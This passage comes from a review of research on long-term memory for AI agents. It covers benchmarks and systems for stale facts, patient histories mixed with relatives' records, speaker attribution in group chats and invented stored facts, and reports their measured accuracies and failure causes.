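- **Compression:** the agent loses details when it writes or rewrites its memory.
- **Interference:** the fact is still stored, but similar records make it harder to find or tell apart.
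- **Revision:** the agent answers with an earlier version of something that has changed.
- **Maintenance:** the agent loses facts after an operation on the system, such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

The conversations are synthetic, and the researchers know the correct value of each planted fact at every point, so a program can score the answers without a language model as judge. The table shows losses after 50 sessions for some of the memory systems that ran on gpt-6-luna.

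| Memory | Facts missing | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages, embedding search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% | 1% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |
| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Latest session plus a short summary | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

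Keeping everything avoided compression but left many outdated versions in the store. The short summary had the opposite problem. Compression had already removed almost everything, which is mainly why the model swap caused no further loss. As Zhu and colleagues emphasise, no system was best on all four measures, but SimpleMem came close to the best on each.

The revision figures come from an extreme test where each changing fact had 24 versions in 50 sessions. In longer histories with only six versions, embedding search found the current version 97% of the time. With 30 versions, it did so 32% of the time.

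### Finding the faulty stage

To locate a fault, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. The agent first works normally, with accuracy A₁. Next, a perfect search hands it every relevant record from its own store, which gives A₂. Finally, it receives the relevant original messages, which gives A₃. In the second and third conditions the agent also sees the competing facts, without being told which is right. The three kinds of error are then:

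retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

If an agent scored 50%, 70% and 95%, for instance, searching would account for 20 points of error, writing for 25 and using the evidence for 5.

One of their cases shows why this helps. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Later the user mentions that Alex has an app called CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. Asked which bank the user's own app works with, agents with six of the seven memory systems named StarlingBank. For three of them, perfect search fixed the answer. Plain embedding search, for example, had found both banks but not the message saying CoinWatch was Alex's. The other three, Mem0 among them, needed the original messages. Mem0 had stored that "it" works with StarlingBank without recording what "it" was, so a better search would not have helped.

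These substitutions are diagnostic tools, since no deployed agent has a perfect search. The main practical fix the study tested was a stronger model, which helped only where the model itself performed the step that was failing. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-6-luna raised accuracy on unchanged facts after 50 sessions from 19% to 87% for the self-edited notebook, and from 8% to 94% for the full history. With embedding search, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62%, because the search still retrieved the wrong messages. With the short summary, accuracy fell from 7% to 2%.

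Even the full history didn't help much with questions about how facts had changed. When facts had 30 versions, gpt-6-luna named the current one 83% of the time but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such totals in a structured form and updating them as facts change, which sounds sensible but hasn't been tested.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

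The newest models in STALE date from March 2026, and no one seems to have published a run of the full benchmark with a flagship model released since then. AgingBench includes newer small models. With the full history in the prompt, gpt-6-luna correctly answered 94% of questions about unchanged facts after 50 sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 97%. Newer models are evidently much better at finding a stated fact in a long text, which should help on STALE too. However, AgingBench states its facts and changes openly, so these scores don't show that the models can infer a change nobody mentioned.

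*TRACE* (2026) reports 91% and 90% on two groups of STALE's propagated conflicts, using a Gemini model and its own method for managing memory. In the original study, Gemini-3.1-pro averaged 46% on propagated conflicts. Part of the improvement must come from something other than the method, such as a different model or setup, because *TRACE*'s "Static" baseline already scored 78% and 70%.

### Expiry dates

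A simple way to limit stale memories is to give each record an expiry date. *Caching for the Future* (2026), a memory design inspired by scrub jays, has a language model estimate how long a record will be useful. If that fails, it falls back on keywords. Records containing a word like "today" expire after two hours, those containing "meeting" or "ticket" after 24 hours, instructions after ten days and everything else after 45 days.

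If these periods were strict expiry dates, the system would lose information it still needs. An allergy would disappear after 45 days. The message of 3 March about the warfarin that Nadia's father had stopped taking contains none of the keywords, so it would expire on 17 April, before she asks about ibuprofen in May. It might even last only a day, because the rule also takes account of the surrounding context, and she was discussing train tickets.

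Expiry dates work better when the user supplies them. Six weeks after the message about the cast, the assistant has good reason to stop assuming that the user can't cycle. It should then check whether she has gone back to her old commute, which it can do only if it archived the record of that commute instead of deleting it.

### Preferring the newest record

When a user states a new value for the same fact, preferring the newest record usually works. *TEPA* (2026) found that this rule matched its more elaborate system on clean updates of single facts. But in a test where the evidence reversed completely, the rule scored 0.210, below the 0.309 of an agent with no memory, while TEPA scored 0.950.

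Nguyen and colleagues warn, though, that the newest record isn't always right. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a message raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user retracts the increase as an error. A program that has overwritten the original figure can't restore it. Such reversals seem hard to handle. The seven memory systems in *EvalMem* (2026) did worst on questions where a fact returned to an earlier state, with an accuracy of 47.3%. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) advises considering the source's reliability as well as the date.

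Recency does nothing for propagated conflicts, because the newest record about the user's commute is still the one about her bike.

Even when the right record ranks first, older ones below it can mislead the model. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two methods that returned the same top record for all 468 questions and differed only in the rest of the retrieved text. When the prompt didn't show dates, answer accuracy differed by 65.6 points. Developers should therefore remove or label outdated records as well as rank the current one first.

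### Asking the user

If the assistant can't tell whether a fact still holds, it can ask. When two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing indicates which is right, MoM keeps both versions and waits for a later message to settle it. CUPMem's "unknown" label could prompt the assistant to ask. Asking is worthwhile when the fact is a drug dose, but a user would soon tire of confirming her tastes before every restaurant suggestion.

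The assistant also has to notice when it needs to ask. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist. When the agents failed, most of their replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user anything. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a checker that reads a draft answer, lists the draft's assumptions about the user, and compares each one with the dated memories. It can then correct the draft, or answer and ask for confirmation. The paper reports that this check often fails on open-ended requests, because the draft relies on the outdated fact without stating it. For example, a draft might suggest leaving home at 8:15 based on a bike ride it never mentions.

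## Patient histories: old doses, relatives' illnesses and missing allergies

Like any other assistant, a health assistant has to keep up with changing facts, but a mistake about a drug can injure someone. It also receives information about several people, because patients ask questions on behalf of parents, partners and children. The right answer may depend on an allergy that the patient mentioned only once, a year earlier, and that the new question doesn't mention or hint at.

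In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of giving an agent a patient's history. The best answered about 52% of questions correctly, but none scored above 42% once the history also contained sessions about relatives and general health.

### Twenty synthetic patients

The researchers used de-identified cases from Afu, a health assistant made by the Chinese company Ant Group, to create 20 patients with chronic illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure. Language models wrote a year-long course of illness for each patient, then played both patient and physician in about 100 consultations. Thirteen licensed physicians corrected implausible illnesses, wrong doses and faulty answers.

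Early in each history, the researchers planted facts that should limit later advice, such as allergies, drugs to avoid and money worries. For example, one patient with diabetes is allergic to sulfonamides, and a doctor might later consider glimepiride, a chemically related diabetes drug. The agent has to remember the allergy and judge whether it matters for glimepiride, since a sulfonamide allergy doesn't automatically rule out that whole class of drugs.

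The benchmark has 1,939 questions. Some ask for an exact fact, a date or the patient's current state. Others are multiple-choice or ask for advice that fits the patient. For the hardest, the agent must explain a chain of causes across three to five records. The agent answers a batch of questions after every ten consultations and can use only what it has heard so far.

A second version adds about 200 distracting sessions per patient, in which the patient asks the assistant general questions, such as how to prevent flu, or asks about a relative who has their own illnesses and drugs. The table shows average accuracy for 11 of the 13 methods, with GPT-5.1 as the backbone model.

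| Memory | Patient's own sessions only | With distracting sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history in the prompt | 51.6% | 38.8% |
| Letta | 51.2% | 41.6% |
| MemOS | 48.2% | 41.0% |
| A-Mem | 44.8% | 29.3% |
| Raw text, embedding search | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| LightMem | 40.3% | 27.3% |
| Mem0 | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Raw text, BM25 | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| REMem (graph) | 33.9% | 32.8% |
| HippoRAG-v2 (graph) | 33.7% | 29.0% |
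| GraphRAG (graph) | 33.7% | 32.0% |

The three graph systems did poorly even without distraction. Wang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose graphs don't suit medical records well, because the records overlap heavily and change in small details. Letta did best on requests for tailored advice, at 52.9% without distraction and 49.5% with it, probably because the text it always keeps in the prompt contains the most important facts.

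Every method did poorly on chains of causes, with accuracy from 12% to 32% without distraction and from 4% to 16% with it. The marking was strict, since an answer had to cite the patient's own figures and give the same mechanism as the reference answer. On tailored advice, the language model judge rejected about 42% of the answers that human reviewers accepted, often because the advice was sensible but didn't mention the patient's details. The agents were therefore probably somewhat better at giving advice than their scores indicate.

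### Does more memory make an agent worse?

Wang and colleagues use the term memory saturation for a decline in performance as memory grows. Medical sessions resemble one another, so the store fills with similar records and the right one becomes harder to find. They also argue that distracting sessions can cause the model to make mistakes about what to keep or update in memory.

Every average in the table fell, but by different amounts. A-Mem and LightMem, where a model writes the records, lost 15.6 and 13.0 points. Embedding search over the raw text lost only 1.4 points and improved on exact facts and current states. These results fit the idea that the distraction mostly harms the records a model writes. But a model also writes Mem0's records, and Mem0 lost only 3.4 points.

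The 12.8-point drop for the raw history has a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues call this method "Long-Context", but its window held 128,000 tokens and each patient's own consultations came to about a million. The whole history therefore fitted only until about the first of the ten rounds of questions. After that, every session about a relative took up space that a session about the patient could have filled. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do with everything in its prompt.

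*MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a memory system tested on the same benchmark, provides better evidence of saturation. The team took 105 early questions whose answers never change and asked each one twice, first at its original point and again after the full history, including the distracting sessions. Embedding search, Mem0 and MemOS each lost 10 to 12 points. Because the questions were identical, harder questions can't explain the decline. Distracting sessions had barely lowered embedding search's score in the other comparison, so the patient's own later visits may reduce its accuracy more than her relatives' illnesses do.

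### Wrong answers without hesitation

An assistant that can't find a patient's allergy should say so. In *MedMemoryBench*, most wrong answers gave no sign that the agent lacked the information. The share ranged from 60% with REMem to 92% with HippoRAG-v2.

The test encouraged this behaviour. None of the prompts told the model it could decline, the one for exact facts told it to name the answer directly, and admitting ignorance earned no credit. The rates therefore show what these agents do by default, and a better prompt might lower them considerably.

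Wang and colleagues also gave Letta, the best system in the test with distraction, 87 safety questions about five of the patients. It answered 60 correctly, or 69%. It gave wrong answers to 9 of the 24 questions about which drug to recommend, 4 of the 12 about drugs the patient had to avoid, and 5 of the 17 about emergencies. The groups are small, but a system that gets almost a third of safety questions wrong isn't fit to give unsupervised advice about drugs.

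### How MedGraph keeps a patient's history

MedGraph stores each fact with its date and the person it concerns. After each session, a language model extracts the facts in a single call. According to its instructions, the speaker is often only passing on news about someone else, so the model should assign each fact by "whose body has the symptom, whose mouth takes the drug". For example, if a patient writes that her husband's hospital stay has raised her blood pressure, the model should record the reading as hers.

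The program then links successive facts into chains. Each chain contains records of one type about one person and one drug, diagnosis or measurement. If a patient and her father both take amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, the program keeps their records in separate chains.

In an invented example, a patient starts on 5 mg of amlodipine in January, and her doctor raises the dose to 10 mg in April. MedGraph adds the second record to the chain and, like Zep, marks the first as ending in April. A question about February gets the 5 mg record, and a question without a date gets the latest one. MedGraph handles measurements differently because a new blood-pressure reading doesn't make the old one untrue. It keeps all the readings and treats the one with the latest date as current.

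To avoid repeats in the chain, the program ignores a new fact if the last record has the same status and already contains every number in the new fact. This rule seems to miss some real changes. Suppose the doctor lowers the dose from 10 mg back to 5 mg in July. The status is "dose changed" both times, and the April record already contains both numbers. As Zhang and colleagues describe the rule, MedGraph would treat the July change as a repeat and keep listing 10 mg as the current dose, unless the original conversation also reached the prompt.

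The chains also order facts by when the program received them. If a patient mentions in June that she briefly took a drug in February, the record of the February use becomes the latest in its chain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a similar one with planned changes.

For each question, the program searches only the patient's own facts and takes the eight best chains or single facts. If the question names a date, it adds other records from that date. It also includes the original wording around the three best matches, which can supply a fact that the extractor missed. In one example, the question was about a blood-pressure reading on 20 March. MedGraph's chain contained no such reading, but the original text of another record from that day mentioned 160/95, and the model answered correctly.

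Finally, every prompt includes a profile listing the patient's diagnoses, drugs and every safety fact on record: allergies, drugs to avoid, dangerous drug combinations, and past operations or bleeding.

### One question about a painkiller

One of the benchmark's patients takes perindopril and spironolactone for her heart and blood pressure. Her doctor had told her to stop taking ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys and dangerously raise potassium when taken with these drugs. Later she asks, "Doctor, my knee pain is back. Can I take a painkiller again?"

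Zhang and colleagues show what four systems gave the model and what it then answered:

| Memory | What reached the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LightMem | Her year of ibuprofen use and, two days later, the order to stop; neither of the other drugs | A single 200 mg dose of ibuprofen is acceptable if the pain is very bad |
| MemOS | Memories about knee pain and exercise | She could consider a painkiller she used before |
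| REMem | General advice and records about another person | Asks whether she is "Xiao Zhou, who used celecoxib" |
| MedGraph | Her current drugs and the warning about ibuprofen | Don't take ibuprofen on your own |

The four answers depended on different steps. MemOS and REMem had stored the warning but didn't retrieve it, because a question about knee pain has little in common with a note about kidneys and potassium. REMem also retrieved another person's records. LightMem did retrieve the order to stop. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing marked the order as current, but the model also failed to follow an instruction it had been given.

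MedGraph didn't need to search for the warning, because the profile puts it in every prompt.

### Do relatives' facts cause the errors?

Zhang and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers, 30 from each of five existing systems. In 108 cases, the evidence given to the model contained health facts about someone other than the patient. In 24 cases, it contained an outdated state or left the current state unclear. In 18, it lacked a safety fact that the answer depended on. Some cases fell into more than one group, and 21 fell into none.

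Agents do sometimes confuse a relative's medical history with the patient's. One patient with diabetes was always tired in the afternoon and asked whether to stop his medicine. Embedding search returned a session about his father's blood-pressure drugs and nothing about the patient. The model reassured him that his father's drugs were probably not the cause of his tiredness.

However, the count of 108 doesn't show that relatives' facts usually caused the failures. Such facts appeared in the evidence for 23% of all questions with embedding search and 74% with LightMem. They may also have appeared because the search missed the right record and returned another in its place, which in these histories is often about a relative. The missing record alone could then explain the wrong answer.

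Zhang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by turning off the filter in their own system. The table shows the results of this test and a second one without the profile, next to those of the five existing systems. All figures are percentages.

| Memory | Overall accuracy | Questions with other people's facts in the evidence | Needed safety fact missing | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
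| Embedding search | 41.4 | 22.8 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.3 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 44.9 |
| MemOS | 39.1 | 40.4 | 59.6 | 39.7 |
| LightMem | 37.1 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 40.8 |
| REMem | 23.0 | 63.6 | 80.9 | 25.6 |
| MedGraph | 51.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 60.4 |
| MedGraph without the filter | 49.6 | 57.8 | 1.1 | 57.1 |
| MedGraph without the profile | 49.3 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 56.0 |

Without the filter, facts about other people reached the model for 57.8% of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, a net loss of about four correct answers per hundred affected questions. Most of the irrelevant facts evidently did not affect GPT-5.1's answers.

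The effect may be larger in systems that give the model only loose notes. Even without the filter, MedGraph gave the model a profile of the patient's own drugs and diagnoses, which would help it detect that a drug belonged to someone else.

Of 11,039 facts from sessions about other people, MedGraph's extractor attributed only 9 to the patient. But those sessions were about a relative or friend from the start, so telling people apart was easier than it would be with Nadia, who mentioned her father's warfarin in the middle of a conversation about train tickets.

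Her example also shows a drawback of the filter. MedGraph would correctly store the warfarin record under her father. But when she then asks, "Can Dad have ibuprofen for his knee?", the search would cover only facts about Nadia and miss that record. The benchmark can't detect this because all its questions concern the patient. An assistant for families would have to work out whom each question is about and then search that person's records.

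### Where the improvement comes from

MedGraph scored 51.9% on 967 questions about ten of the patients. Embedding search, the best of the five existing systems, scored 10.5 points lower. With Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, MedGraph led by 10.4 points.

To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues tried plain BM25 searches. Searching whole raw sessions gave 33.0%, and searching MedGraph's extracted facts gave 43.6%. Extraction thus accounts for more than half of the 18.9-point gap between raw sessions and the full system.

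Embedding search was better than BM25 at searching the raw conversations. It scored 41.4%, only 2.2 points below the extracted facts, even though the extracted facts kept the filter for other people's facts. Compared with embedding search, most of the gain comes from the rest of the system: the chains, the search by date, the original wording and the profile. These helped most with questions about dates, raising accuracy from 54.2% to 68.4%, and with tailored advice, raising it from 19.2% to 37.9%.

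Even with its chains, MedGraph did only about as well as Mem0, which overwrites old facts, on questions about the patient's current state. MedGraph answered 61 of the 100 questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 63. On a broader set of 204 questions that depended on a changed state or dose, MedGraph answered 60.3% correctly and Mem0 answered 55.4%.

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) also supports keeping a record of each change. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues built a memory that does this and tested it on four clinical benchmarks. They gave every system the same length of evidence, which the MedGraph study did not. In paired comparisons, their memory did significantly better six times and never significantly worse.

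The two studies of this benchmark emphasise different causes of memory failure, but their findings are compatible because a badly written record often causes a failed search. Wang and colleagues call search the main bottleneck and attribute about 40% of the failures they inspected to it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in about two thirds of the existing systems' failures, the needed fact was absent, incomplete, not linked to the person it concerned, or in a form that was hard to find. In the example of the diabetic patient and his father, a label showing whose drugs they were would have let the program exclude them.

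Zhang and colleagues also found flaws in the benchmark. In 15 of the 40 wrong answers from MedGraph that they checked, the reference answer or the judge was at fault. If that share held for all its errors, about 18 of the 48 points MedGraph lost were unrelated to its memory. One doubtful question asks for a patient's current dose of sertraline, an antidepressant, "if" he had cut it to 25 mg three months earlier. The reference answer is 50 mg, because the records contain no such cut. Four systems answered 25 mg, which is a reasonable answer to a hypothetical question, at least as worded in the English translation.

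### Safety facts that never leave the profile

How often a patient mentions a fact is a poor guide to its importance. *LLM-based Medical Assistant Personalization with Short- and Long-Term Memory Coordination* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that moved a note into permanent memory only after it had come up a set number of times, and regularly cleared the short-term store. Such a system could permanently store a patient's repeated complaints about the waiting room but lose a penicillin allergy she mentioned only once.

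MedGraph instead shows a profile containing every safety fact with every question. Across 89 questions that depended on a particular drug or allergy warning, the evidence lacked that warning for one question with the profile and for about half without it.

Having the warning helped less on a larger set of 180 safety questions, where accuracy was 56.0% without the profile and 60.4% with it. Some of the remaining errors must come from how the answers were marked, but the model may also fail to apply a warning it has been given, as LightMem's model did with the order to stop ibuprofen.

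MedGraph also never removes a safety fact. If tests show that a patient isn't allergic to penicillin, the allergy stays in her profile, and the model may advise against the best antibiotic for years. The warning about ibuprofen would likewise remain after the patient stopped taking perindopril and spironolactone. The extractor might add the test result as a new safety fact, and the model could then work out which of the two is correct, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

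This caution makes some sense, because a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one, and a program that could delete allergies might delete a real one after misreading a conversation. A safer way to allow corrections would be to keep the old entry and mark it as ruled out, with the date and the test. Clearing out a long list of outdated warnings could also leave more room for the patient's current drugs, because the profile has a budget of about 1,600 characters and never shortens the safety part.

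### PIA: a health memory in production

The Korean company NAVER runs a health memory for its users, which a consumer health agent calls on every turn. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe the memory as closer to a medical chart than to a diary.

PIA sorts facts into 23 types of record, each with its own fields. Taking one tablet and starting a course of tablets are different types, so a single missed dose doesn't look like the end of a treatment. Every record includes a quotation from the user, the date of the event and the date of the conversation.

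The language model isn't allowed to calculate dates. It copies a phrase such as "three days ago" or "a ten-day supply" exactly, and ordinary code works out the date. If the user gave no time, the event's date stays empty. This avoids the kind of wrong start date that Zep gave Nadia's new job.

PIA stores a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a dictionary of 319 tests and 4,494 alternative names, and holds the rest for people to review. If a user asks about a test that isn't on record, PIA returns nothing, whereas a similarity search would return the closest match, which would be the wrong test. PIA doesn't yet check drug names this way when it stores them.

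PIA's users can correct or delete their records, which deals with the disproved allergy better than MedGraph's permanent list. But PIA also keeps a second copy of each conversation in a separate memory for looser searches. Yoon and colleagues describe corrections only to the main records, so it isn't clear whether the second copy changes too.

Yoon and colleagues tested PIA on 20 synthetic users and didn't compare it with any other memory system. The part that selects what to store never stored a statement it should have ignored, but it missed 10.9% of those it should have stored. The researchers attribute the misses to a cautious default, which is odd because the model's instructions are to keep a statement when in doubt. The misses would be a serious weakness if they included allergies.

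Running the system also revealed a reporting bias that no storage rule can fix. People tend to mention sleep when it goes wrong, and in a pilot study eight of the nine nights that users reported were bad. An average of such reports reflects users' worst nights, so PIA now treats nights without a report as missing data. The same bias probably affects reports of pain, mood and missed tablets, and an agent that summarises them could conclude that a patient is getting worse when she has merely stopped mentioning her good days.

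### Tests with real patients' data

Some newer tests use real medical records. *MedCache* (2026) builds a benchmark from the hospital records of 91 patients, with 1,152 admissions and an average span of 5.8 years. The average patient has 2,125 laboratory measurements of 88 kinds, or about 24 of each, so a system must find the right measurement as well as the right test. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) used real hospital histories to simulate 90 days of daily conversations with 20 users. Its agent, which checks lessons before storing them, outperformed three other memory systems.

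*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary care. Its system, Healink, answers questions that patients send after a consultation. The researchers collected 400 real questions from clinics in China, along with the physicians' original replies, and had GPT-4 Turbo score how much of each reply Healink covered. The full system scored 7.33 out of 10, compared with 6.62 when its memory component was removed. Checking answers against the patient's prescription contributed the most.

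Sixteen physicians also rated the replies to 85 of the questions without knowing who had written them. They gave Healink, using its best model, 4.93 out of 6, and the original physicians 4.33. Most of the difference was in completeness, and the original physicians had been answering 40 to 60 such questions per shift. The result is encouraging for short replies based on a current prescription, but every question was the first in its exchange, so the study didn't test a memory built up over months of conversation.

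No published trial appears to have measured health outcomes in patients who used an agent with long-term memory. NAVER has evaluated PIA on real users over time, but Yoon and colleagues say privacy rules prevent them from publishing the results.

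## Facts credited to the wrong speaker or never said: GroupMemBench and HaluMem

The health assistants sometimes confused a patient's drugs with a relative's. In a team's chat channel, an agent has to keep track of what each of many people said, and they may disagree. Suppose Ana writes, "Could we make Friday the deadline for the report?" and Ben replies, "No, we won't have the sales figures by then." If the agent then records "The deadline is Friday" in its memory, the error occurs during storage, before any search.

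This could happen if a program that processes one message at a time writes the record before Ben replies, then stores nothing from his reply. The program may also correctly store "Ana proposed Friday as the deadline" and shorten it later. According to *Always-On Agents*, consolidation usually loses a record's source first, because it turns many sourced records into one unsourced summary. Voice assistants can go wrong even earlier. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes assistants that mistook a nearby or similar-sounding person for their user and let that person change the user's request.

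### GroupMemBench: invented workplaces with up to 18 people

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on synthetic workplace chats. The researchers, from UC Santa Barbara and Microsoft, created 30,000 messages for each of four industries, with 6 to 18 participants per industry.

A program built a graph of projects, topics, stages of work and people. For each message, it used the graph to choose an author and a place in the conversation, and GPT-5 wrote the text to suit that person's role and style. About a quarter of the replies disagreed with an earlier point. Some messages contained deliberate mistakes, and teams occasionally reversed their decisions.

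The benchmark tests three properties of group memory:

- **Group dynamics:** people debate in threads and reply to one another across topics, so the order of the messages alone doesn't show what answers what.
- **Speakers' beliefs:** people hold different views, and the right answer can depend on who is asking.
- **Language adapted to the audience:** "token" may mean a piece of text to a language specialist and a login credential to a system designer.

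Each question has a particular asker. A model drafted it from a message in the chat, and an agent with a search tool tried to answer it. If the agent succeeded, the program made the question harder, and it kept only questions that the agent failed to answer correctly. The scores below therefore come from questions selected for difficulty, and systems would probably do much better on colleagues' everyday questions.

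GPT-4o-mini built the memories for the systems that needed a language model, and GPT-5 answered the questions. BM25 and embedding search used the original messages, labelled with the speaker, role and time. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Several messages | Changed decisions | Role-specific terms | Questions about "I" | Dates | Never mentioned | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
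| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Embedding search | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
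| GraphRAG | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |

Only Hindsight, which rewrites messages as notes that name the people involved, scored higher than BM25. The percentages fit a total of 715 questions, so Hindsight's lead is 20 answers, which could be chance. Building its memory cost an average of $32 per industry, while BM25 made no model calls. However, Hindsight had a large advantage on role-specific terms, where matching keywords is least useful.

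Mem0 did best on questions about facts that nobody had mentioned, where the right response is to decline to answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how little it stores. It scored only 4.7% on questions about changed decisions, which they attribute to its saving new statements alongside obsolete ones.

Writing the records with newer models than GPT-4o-mini evidently didn't fix the problem. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*, ran the benchmark with newer models for every step. Mem0 scored 21.6% and BM25 44.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 20.3% and 46.2% with GPT-5.6-luna.

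### One question in eight systems

Yang and colleagues traced one question through all eight systems. A compliance officer asked who he needed to agree with on formatting rules. He had earlier written that he needed Finance and Data Engineering "aligned on the same formatting rules".

BM25, embedding search and Hindsight all led to the right answer. Hindsight had rewritten the message but kept the officer, his request and both teams together in one note. Mem0 had reduced several messages to the near-useless record "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies", and the model guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". GraphRAG returned a general summary that didn't contain the officer's request.

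Yang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what a system writes to memory. That fits Mem0 and GraphRAG, but the other three failures look more like search errors. The records that A-Mem, MemGPT and HippoRAG retrieved still included their authors' names. But the searches had found other people's messages about formatting, and with HippoRAG the model combined their requests into one long list of teams. A search limited to the officer's own messages would probably have found the answer.

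Across the whole benchmark, systems failed to retrieve the necessary message for 41% to 79% of questions. They retrieved it but still answered wrongly for 7% to 24%. These figures don't distinguish messages that a system damaged while storing them from messages that it stored well but couldn't find.

### HaluMem: comparing the store with the conversation

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked the stored records directly. They created 20 synthetic users, who each had about 70 sessions with an assistant, and labelled what a memory system should store from each session. After each session, GPT-4o compared the system's records with the labels and the conversation.

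An invented fact has no basis in the conversation, while a wrong fact distorts something the user did say. In one example, a user says her new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". An omitted fact is missing from the store or lacks an essential detail.

The researchers also had the assistant make false remarks that the user never confirmed. In one conversation, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported him. The user thanks it and talks about "Linda and Joseph", but the system stores Mark as the friend.

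The table shows the results in percentages. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface couldn't list all the records from a session.

| System | Expected facts stored | Accuracy of stored records | False remarks ignored | Updates: correct / wrong / omitted | Answers: correct / wrong / omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 / 0.4 / 37.5 | 67.2 / 15.2 / 17.6 |
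| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 / 0.4 / 52.3 | 55.5 / 21.9 / 22.6 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 / 0.3 / 75.2 | 54.7 / 19.3 / 26.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 / 1.2 / 82.5 | 54.1 / 22.2 / 23.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 / 0.5 / 74.0 | 53.0 / 19.2 / 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 / 0.6 / 94.3 | 35.3 / 30.0 / 34.7 |

The accuracy of stored records combines invented and wrong facts. A fully supported record earned one mark, a partly supported one half a mark, and an unsupported one nothing. Mem0's 60.9% therefore doesn't mean that it invented 39% of its records. If u is the share with no support and p the share with partial support, then

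u + p/2 = 0.39.

The share of records with any unsupported content, u + p, could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Most of the low scores came from records about things other than the labelled facts. Mem0's records about the labelled facts were 86% accurate, which means that the remaining third averaged only about 14%. Some of the records marked down may have been true, because the judge was given only the current session and its labels, and could have penalised a record that correctly added something from an earlier session.

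MemOS stored the most true facts but also 55% of the assistant's false remarks. Memobase left out most of the false remarks and most of the true facts. Recording who said what would help, because a program could then reject claims about the user's life that came only from the assistant.

Several of the researchers also developed MemOS, the system that came first, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

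### How an omission limits the later steps

For a question that depends on one fact, the chance of a correct answer based on memory is roughly

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(found if stored) × P(used correctly if found).

Mem0 stored 42.9% of the expected facts. Even with perfect search and reasoning, it could answer only about 43% of questions about a single fact chosen at random. If a question needs two facts and the omissions are independent, the limit falls to 18%. For MemOS, the limits are 74% for one fact and 55% for two.

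Mem0 scored 53.0% rather than 43%, partly because it stored important facts more often than trivial ones. In addition, 828 of the 3,467 questions are about something the user never mentioned, so a system with an empty memory can answer them correctly by saying it doesn't know. These questions matter more in a longer version of the test, where the researchers inserted unrelated questions and maths problems until each history reached about a million tokens. There Mem0 stored 3.2% of the expected facts but answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. Much of that score may have come from the 24% of questions that had no answer in the conversation.

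Omissions also affect updating. If a system never stored that the user disliked parrots, it has no old record to revise when she changes her mind. It could still save her new opinion as a new fact, but the systems mostly failed to. Very few updates were wrong, but the systems also made few updates. Among Memobase's updates that the judge marked correct or wrong, about one in ten was wrong.

An invented fact can also distort how an agent records later facts. If an agent has stored an invented Friday deadline and Ana's team later agrees on Tuesday, the agent may record that the deadline moved from Friday to Tuesday. It could then tell a manager that the team missed its original deadline.

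An experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the way records are written affects accuracy. They trained a small model to write better records and kept the search and the answering model fixed. Accuracy on 305 questions about social groups rose from 57.4% to 68.2%. With a much larger model writing the records, it was 71.5%.

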